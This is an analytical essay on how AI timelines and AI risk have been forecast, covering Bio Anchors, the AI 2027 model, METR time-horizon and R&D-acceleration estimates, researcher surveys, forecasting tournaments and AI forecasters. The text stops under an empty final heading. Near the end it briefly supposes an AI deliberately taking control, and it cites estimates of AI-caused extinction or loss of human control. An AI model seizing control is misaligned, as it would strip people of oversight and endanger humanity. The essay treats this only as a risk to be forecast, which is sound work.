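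Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. The essay is an imaginary conversation that begins in 1988 with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had used the brain's computing power to predict strong AI in 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought we could predict that someone would build AGI eventually, since brains show it is possible. But he thought people almost never predict the timing of an invention correctly until it is about two years away, and often not even then. If he had to say which way Cotra was wrong, he would say her dates were too late.

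Defenders of the report answered that Cotra used the anchors to set rough limits rather than to find the exact requirement. Perhaps AGI needs at least as much computation as a human brain performs during childhood and no more than was performed over the whole of evolution. This is a reasonable start, but the limits are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the forecast date depends largely on how the possibilities between them are weighted.

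### Finding the mistake

By 2026, a median in the 2050s looked much too late to most people who forecast AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examined why, using John Crox's 2025 comparison of the model's inputs with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had forecast spending and the price of computation well, so she had more or less predicted the huge data centres that companies have since built. She had ignored the possibility that companies would train each system for longer. Her worst mistake was to put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when the later estimate is about 200%. Over six years, the lower rate makes training about 5 times as efficient and the higher rate 729 times.

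Cotra based her 30% on a measurement and her own judgement. The measurement came from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. Cotra lowered this figure because she suspected that researchers would make slower progress towards transformative AI than on a narrow test with a clear score. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other and that many readers would want to change it.

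Later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on AlexNet's task, but had much more left to find at the frontier of AI. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the gap between 30% and 200% came from Cotra's adjustment and two-thirds from the measurement she started with. So a measurement can mislead a forecaster more than a guess if it measures the wrong thing.

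Crox could find the mistake because Cotra had separately forecast several things that people could observe within five years. If she had said only that transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2052, nobody could have checked any of her reasoning by 2025. This is a good answer to critics who say that nothing can count against a long-range AI forecast.

But the data tested only Cotra's forecast of how much computation developers would have. Nobody can test the anchors until someone trains transformative AI. In Astral Codex Ten's view, they fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is only an impression. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the anchors, so the post-mortem doesn't settle his objection. He does seem to have been right that the dates were too late, but only by comparison with what forecasters now expect, since transformative AI hasn't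 arrived.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that added a feedback loop to Cotra's. He divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more computation, adjusted for better algorithms, it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating them all. As AI takes over more of the tasks, research speeds up and produces better systems, which can take over still more. The loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s when it uses the faster growth in computation and algorithms that companies have achieved. Correcting the growth rates changed the median about as much as adding the feedback loop had. The model still relies on a guess about how much more computation it would take to get from 20% to full automation.

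### The AI 2027 model and its curve

*AI 2027* used measurements of what AI could do instead of comparisons with the brain. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, mentions a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That figure is the time a person would need, and the model may finish such a task in minutes.

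AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extended the trend in time horizons to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the work of a company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. METR had measured the past horizons, but the forecasters had to judge how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, how much AI would speed up its own development, and what curve the trend would follow.

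With an exponential curve, every doubling of the horizon takes the same time. The forecasters also gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 4 and the one after that about 3.6. The total time for any number of doublings, however large, is less than:

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

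On this curve, AI can therefore do tasks of any length in under four years, whatever it could do at the start.

This is why titotal found the model so insensitive to data. Suppose a superhuman coder is 20 doublings away. If today's systems were a thousand times worse, it would be 30 doublings away. The extra ten doublings would take 45 months on the exponential curve but less than four months on the superexponential curve. A critic ran the forecasters' code with starting horizons as short as 15 milliseconds and showed them how little the answer changed. Lifland agreed that this insensitivity was probably wrong. He said the forecasters had in effect chosen the settings to suit the actual horizon at the time, and would have thought such a steep curve much less likely if AI had been far less capable.

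The forecasters have a theoretical reason for expecting the curve to bend upwards. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon will have no upper limit, and no exponential curve reaches infinity in finite time. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the bend will start in 2025 or 2040, or whether each doubling will take 10% or 1% less time than the last. Critics also suspected double counting, because the model included both a steeper curve and a boost from AI already helping researchers, and the recent speed-up in METR's data could support either one. Lifland replied that either effect could occur without the other.

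In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters defended publishing the model by arguing that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Their own forecasts also drew on more than the model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely year.

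The blogger Dynomight drew a different lesson from the dispute: a forecaster might do better to plot the data and draw the rest of the curve by eye. This is partly a matter of honesty, because anyone can see that a hand-drawn curve is someone's judgement and can draw a different one. In a program with a dozen settings, "each doubling takes 10% less time" looks like a minor technical detail, although it can determine the date almost by itself. If the modeller chose that setting because the result looked plausible, the forecast also rests on her judgement.

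A hand-drawn curve would have been much less useful for the post-mortem on Cotra's model. If she had drawn a line that reached transformative AI in 2052, Crox could have said that it looked too low by 2025, but not that she was right about spending and wrong about algorithmic progress. A drawing also can't show how a chip shortage would change the date. A model is therefore preferable to a drawing if someone can check its parts separately. Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices could be checked this way, but 11 data points were too few to test the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

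Forecasters can also show readers several curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fits eight formulas to each set of data, ranging from a constant rate of progress to the fastest growth, and repeats this for four ways of choosing which AI models to count. Readers can see how much depends on the choice of curve, though not which curve will hold in future.

### Longer timelines, then shorter ones

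The AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025. The new version separates the automation of coding from the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", which exists when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher comes later because it must also match the best human researchers' taste.

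With each input at its median value, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project explained where the five years came from:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | About 2 years |
| New estimates for inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computation and staff | About 1 year |
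| Experiments also need computation, which the old model left out | About 1 year |

Part of the two-year change came from correcting a programming error. Another part came from an assumption the forecasters hadn't noticed, that research never gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Slower-than-predicted growth in time horizons accounted for only about 0.6 of the five years. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo publicly described the revision by saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, which was true but explains little of the change in the model.

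When Kokotajlo tried a purely exponential trend, keeping his other inputs fixed, his forecast date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. If he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling every four months, as they recently had, the date was 2030. Titotal's complaint about the curve therefore still applied to the new model.

The table shows how the medians of two of the forecasters have moved since then. Every median includes the forecaster's own adjustments to the model's output.

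| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

METR's measurements drove most of the change in April. METR had revised its set of tasks and tested new models. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revised estimates, put the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold in METR's original estimate. The AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. If an automated coder were 12 doublings away, going from 5.5 months to 4 would bring it forward by a year and a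 half.

Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of how capable an automated coder would need to be. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If task length doubles every four months, a simple exponential trend reaches one year about six months before it reaches three. His median moved by about a year and a half in all, so his opinion of one model may account for a third of the change.

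By then, the time horizon was becoming harder to measure. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by the blogger foxphilip, reported that the longest horizon was 12 hours, close to the most that METR's tasks could measure, which made the latest results especially noisy. Longer tasks are expensive to build, and someone has to pay skilled people to complete them for comparison. Kokotajlo had worried in December that METR might have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters would most need to know whether the trend was bending upwards.

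In August, Lifland and colleagues gave most weight to a different input, "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They assumed that the gain, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that the gain doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

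The threshold is easier to judge than with time horizons, but current uplift is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an April survey. METR (2026) had concluded that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report was little evidence of overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. With the same doubling time and threshold, an uplift of 4 gives an automated coder in autumn 2027, 1.2 gives spring 2029 and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

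Kokotajlo was encouraged that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave almost the same date. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results first. But Lifland and colleagues admitted that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed, even though they tried not to look at the results. One person's expectations about AI influenced all three sets of guesses, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if three people had each used one method independently.

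They also said for the first time that all their forecasts assumed companies would go as fast as technically feasible. Until then, some had assumed this and others had been unclear. The small change between April and August may therefore partly reflect a change in the question.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The November revision resulted mainly from a study of Anthropic that METR conducted from mid-August to late October, using the company's internal data and interviews with about 15 of its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

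Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main measurement, that scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that acceleration is the 0.9 increase over the earlier rate, then 80% of it is about 0.7, which fits the 1.7-times speed-up that the AI Futures Project attributed to AI.

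The rate of improvement in test scores is a measurement, although an uncertain one, but the share due to AI is mostly a judgement. If AI still accounted for 80% of the gain, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.24 at a total speed-up of 1.3, and by a factor of 2.6 at a total of 3. The lower figure would have fitted well with earlier expectations. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. How much the report should surprise a forecaster therefore depends on where in METR's range the true speed-up lies.

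According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. On the other hand, automating more research could speed progress up further. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that, in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said of an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company's research would not be 12 times as fast, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

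Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details would risk giving others "a road map" for going faster. The public therefore mostly has to take on trust the input that moved the forecasts most in 2026. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, which someone who looked only at the released models could still argue.

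Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of turning the estimate into a date for a superhuman AI researcher. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave the second half of 2027. An Anthropic graph of how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and self-reported productivity gave mid-2028. The simulations that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November gave the earliest date, February 2027. Adding one earlier data point, a speed-up of 1.2 in May, made the date noticeably later, because in most of those simulations the speed-up grew faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

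In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters should rely less on such tests and more on what AI does at work. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI can reliably complete in messy, everyday work are much shorter than METR's tests suggest. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted.

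This is a serious objection to any forecast that treats a certain test result as a sign that AI can replace researchers. It doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, which is a different company. AI can also speed up research even if people have to divide the work into short tasks. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to do the messy work too. If AI's performance at work keeps falling further behind its performance on tests, forecasts based on the tests will be too early.

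### Proper updating or weak constraint

A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* asked the forecasters how volatile their estimates were and whether readers should expect large swings with little warning. In December 2025, Lifland expected an automated coder in 2032. Less than a year later, in November 2026, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, in 2027.

The forecasters can defend these changes as proper updating. In December, Kokotajlo made his reasoning open to counterevidence by listing some of the observations that would change his mind. He said his timeline would get shorter if benchmark trends continued or sped up, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He also thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, because companies had recently begun spending heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks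 and receives rewards for success, and he didn't think they could keep increasing that spending so fast. Progress sped up instead, and he shortened his timeline, as he had said he would.

The size of the changes is harder to defend. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and had seen mostly the same evidence. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. A 40-year gap means that the model and the data left much to each forecaster's judgment. Lifland also adjusted the models' dates by instinct. He put the superhuman coder later than the *AI 2027* model did, and by December 2025 he was glad he had. He then moved the new model's date from late 2030 to mid-2032 for similar reasons, but by November 2026 that adjustment looked like a mistake.

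Another problem is that using the METR report to filter the simulations updates the inputs of a model that did badly, but doesn't move any weight to models that did better. Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. If a rival model had given it a 20% chance, the observation would favour the rival by more than 5 to 1. The forecasters did compare the result with simpler methods, but reached no strong conclusions about what was wrong with the model.

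The three revisions of 2026 all moved towards earlier dates. If each had been equally likely to go either way, all three would move in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this alone is little evidence that the forecasters had been updating too slowly. Mowshowitz thinks they had been, but also worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than just a possibility. Both could be true if people ignored many small signs and then reacted too strongly to one report. The belief-movement test can't settle this from a list of median dates.

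These models should constrain the date more tightly as a milestone gets closer. A one-month error in the doubling time moves the predicted date by 16 months when 16 doublings remain, but by only four months when four remain. Forecasters in late 2026 can therefore be less precise about the rate of progress than Cotra needed to be in 2020 and still get closer to the right year. But this helps only if they are right about how many doublings remain, which depends on the threshold, still the part of the model they know least about.

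The models support a P(doom) even less, because none of their equations describes how well people will be able to control advanced AI. A government could still use a better estimate of when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive to work out how much time it has to prepare.

If the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 fails, measurements of how much AI speeds up research could help show why. If the speed-up stayed near 1.7, the forecasters were wrong to expect it to keep growing. If it reached 10 and companies still needed people to choose the experiments, the forecasters were wrong about how large a speed-up would mean that AI could replace researchers. For a fair test, they would need to publish the speed-up their model predicts for each quarter of 2027 before METR or anyone else measures it.

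## How past long-range and AI forecasts have turned out

People have published long-range predictions for generations, and predictions about AI since the 1950s. Many of the deadlines have passed, so we can score those predictions even though we can't yet score the forecasts for 2027.

### Forecasts made decades ahead

Most old predictions are poor evidence of how well people forecast. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed attempts to check forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Forecasters had often worded their predictions too vaguely for anyone to judge them, and they rarely gave probabilities. Even a clear forecast could be hard to check if nobody had kept the data. When a forecast came true, reviewers usually couldn't tell how difficult it had been. For example, someone in 1970 could have correctly predicted that France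 would be a democracy in 2000 just by assuming that nothing would change. The review therefore leaves defenders of long-range forecasts without a good record to cite, though it doesn't show that people forecast badly over decades.

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists for the probabilities that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues published the results in 2023 as *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage even at short range. Such research is so scarce that the blog Astral Codex Ten calls a study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot".

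Tetlock's result offers only modest support for AI forecasts. He deliberately chose things that change slowly. A country that wants a nuclear weapon also follows a path that other countries have taken, so specialists know which reactors and enrichment plants to look for. Nobody has built AGI, so AI specialists have no such path to compare with present events.

### Early predictions about AI

Some of AI's founders made predictions that were clear enough to test and turned out to be wrong. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

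Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters most often said that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing.

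This history is a good reason to distrust an expert who simply names a date. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasters who derive probabilities from measured trends, since Simon had almost nothing to measure. It also shows that AI forecasts can be much too early, although most recent errors have been forecasts that were too late.

### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

The organisers of the largest survey of AI researchers did ask for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date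 for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

The 69-year gap looks like an effect of wording. Sarma and colleagues explain it by saying that full automation of labour also requires businesses to deploy the machines, but Grace and colleagues had told both groups to consider what was feasible, not what businesses would adopt. The people asked about occupations had first given dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made them think of obstacles that the group asked about "every task" did not consider.

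Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. But if AI researchers had settled credences about what machines will be able to do, a change of wording wouldn't have moved the median by 69 years. Many of them probably worked out an answer on the spot.

Asking the researchers when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, made the predicted wait between three and four times as long at both the 10% and 50% levels. In 2023, they gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037, which are waits of 4 and 14 years. At the 50% level, the waits were 24 and 93 years.

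Wording also affected the answers about extinction. Respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, but 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it, so these medians can't both be the group's stable credence.

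Comparing surveys with the same wording avoids part of this problem. A year earlier, the median dates had been 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so they moved 13 and 48 years closer. This is good evidence that researchers came to expect faster progress after ChatGPT's release, even though neither date is much evidence of when AGI will arrive. A defender of subjective probability can treat the gap between the task and occupation dates as a fault that better surveys could correct. Organisers could show each person both questions and ask them to reconcile their answers, though nobody knows whether they would move towards 2047 or 2116.

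### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had much longer to think. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI and other sources of catastrophic risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

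Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts so that the two groups could argue. In the last stage, each merged team saw another team's work. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. Because the organisers could not pay them for being right about 2100, they offered bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

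The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. According to the Institute's announcement, the median expert gave a 20% probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 6% probability of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, and superforecasters put it at 2.1%. Their median estimates for extinction caused by AI were 3% and 0.38%, the figures Narayanan and Kapoor cite. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from general views about how dangerous the world is, not from evidence about AI.

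According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the groups' views closer together. But few people changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians patiently weighing evidence about the future, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm their views, since no outcome was likely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

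The first of these findings has an innocent explanation, because someone may sincerely think that AI will become dangerous only after 2030. Bayesians who disagree about what the evidence means also needn't converge. The worried participants' overestimation is harder to excuse. It shows that they misjudged their colleagues, but they may still have judged AI correctly.

The format also made persuasion difficult. Participants who commented on the Institute's announcement recalled arguing in written threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and sometimes waiting more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Their 3%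 is therefore a poor estimate of what AI experts in general believe.

The Forecasting Research Institute later held a more intensive discussion among 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about the risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics put it at 0.12% after 80 hours of work, up from 0.1%. The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds, but they expected one of the best to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or some other severe harm to humanity in that time, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon the danger would come and how severe it would be.

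*The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* argues that the two sides would have converged more if they had worked with models such as Davidson's, where each could change an input and see the effect. That would probably have helped them find where they disagreed, but Kokotajlo and Lifland shared a model and still differed by decades on the date by which they were nearly sure an automated coder would exist.

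### How the near-term forecasts scored

By 2025 the Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On the three AI benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected AI to win olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI did so in July 2025.

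Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. So the tournament doesn't show that people generally underestimate new technology. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Part of the AI experts' success may therefore have come from enthusiasm for their own subject.

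Across all 38 questions, experts working in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple rules: assuming no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, these results give little reason to prefer a superforecaster's judgement to a trend line when the subject is AI.

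Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best AI system to score about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it scored 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that forecasters underestimated progress again in the next contest, and that AI experts underestimated it even more. In a study of biological risk by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts expected AI to reach one critical threshold only after 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

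The tournament's next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does say so, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he does not, it would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

### The expert panel

In November 2025 the Institute launched a panel of 339 experts, whom it surveys repeatedly alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the panel's first results, the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer.

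Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the experts had judged whether slow, moderate or rapid progress would *best match* the world in 2030, not how likely each scenario was to happen in full. An expert who expected AI to outcompete every engineer but cure no diseases might still choose "rapid". The 23% is therefore probably higher than the chance they would have given to everything in the scenario happening.

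The question also asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was to be the most popular choice. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 60% "moderate" will answer 23% for "rapid", although she thinks it has no chance of being the most popular choice. One of the panel's own forecasters admitted misunderstanding this. An Institute staff member agreed that the published figure needed the words "best matching" and promised to revise the report. The episode doesn't discredit the panel's other results, but it shows that reducing a careful survey to one percentage can easily distort what it found.

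Later questions were clearer. In May and June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. This reversed the usual order of experts and superforecasters. In 2022, superforecasters had given extinction a much lower probability than experts had. Someone can evidently expect serious accidents and still doubt they will grow into a catastrophe.

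The panel is too young to have much of a record, but an event soon came close to settling one of its questions. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, so a person who foresaw almost exactly what happened would have got no credit for it, at least not yet.

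### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have themselves become good forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some questions in ForecastBench, the Institute's ongoing test, are generated from data such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A system built by the company Cassi AI ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

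Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the outcome, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026). The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they usually do better in teams. The Institute had warned that comparing new AI systems with old human forecasts becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices, because an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the market price they were given. On these questions, then, the humans hadn't shown they could improve on copying either.

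Live competitions avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In the summer, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the site's current seasonal cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems took first, second and fifth place on 5 September. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. But Metaculus also compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August and found a statistical tie. On short-range questions, AI systems are now about level with leading human forecasters.

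It is much less clear what this implies about 2050. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions are mostly those with the shortest deadlines. The best evidence that skill extends over time comes from a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If the same factor of five held over longer periods, a superforecaster would predict events 25 years ahead as well as others predict them five years ahead. Nobody has tested this, and Hadshar, writing with the Institute, found only limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to long-range questions or to AI.

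AI might make such a test possible. Researchers could train a system only on text from before a certain date, ask it about the following decades, and score the answers immediately. They would have to make sure no later text had leaked into the training data. Even then, a good result would show only that the system could forecast the past century, which contained no AGI.

### From small losses to large ones

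In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which forecasts catastrophe by taking the median forecast of four leading AI models and updating it as events occur. The table compares the first results, from *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), with the expert panel's median answers. Each figure is the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity.

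| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Agreement between these and human estimates would be weak evidence, because the models' training data presumably included many human estimates of the same risk.

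The models also forecast smaller harms, such as cyberattacks and epidemics that cause 100,000 deaths or an equivalent $220 billion in damage. Harford sees this as an advantage because we can observe smaller losses, and they may be evidence about larger ones. If AI incidents repeatedly turn out worse than the models forecast, we should trust their low estimates of catastrophe less.

Astronomers do something similar when they infer the frequency of large asteroid impacts from small ones. But the inference depends on knowing how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Suppose AI causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths once every five years, or five such events in 25 years. An event with a billion deaths is a million times larger. If events become three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, the chance of one that large within 25 years is about 0.7%. If they become five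 times rarer, it is about 0.03%. We couldn't work out which rate is right from a few small incidents. An AI deliberately taking control would also be a different kind of event from a power grid failing, so the frequency of such failures may not be a good guide to its likelihood.

Good scores on the smaller harms would therefore increase confidence in the models' forecasts of such harms. Whether they should also increase confidence in the 6% depends on a theory of how one kind of harm leads to the other.

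### What the errors towards slowness show

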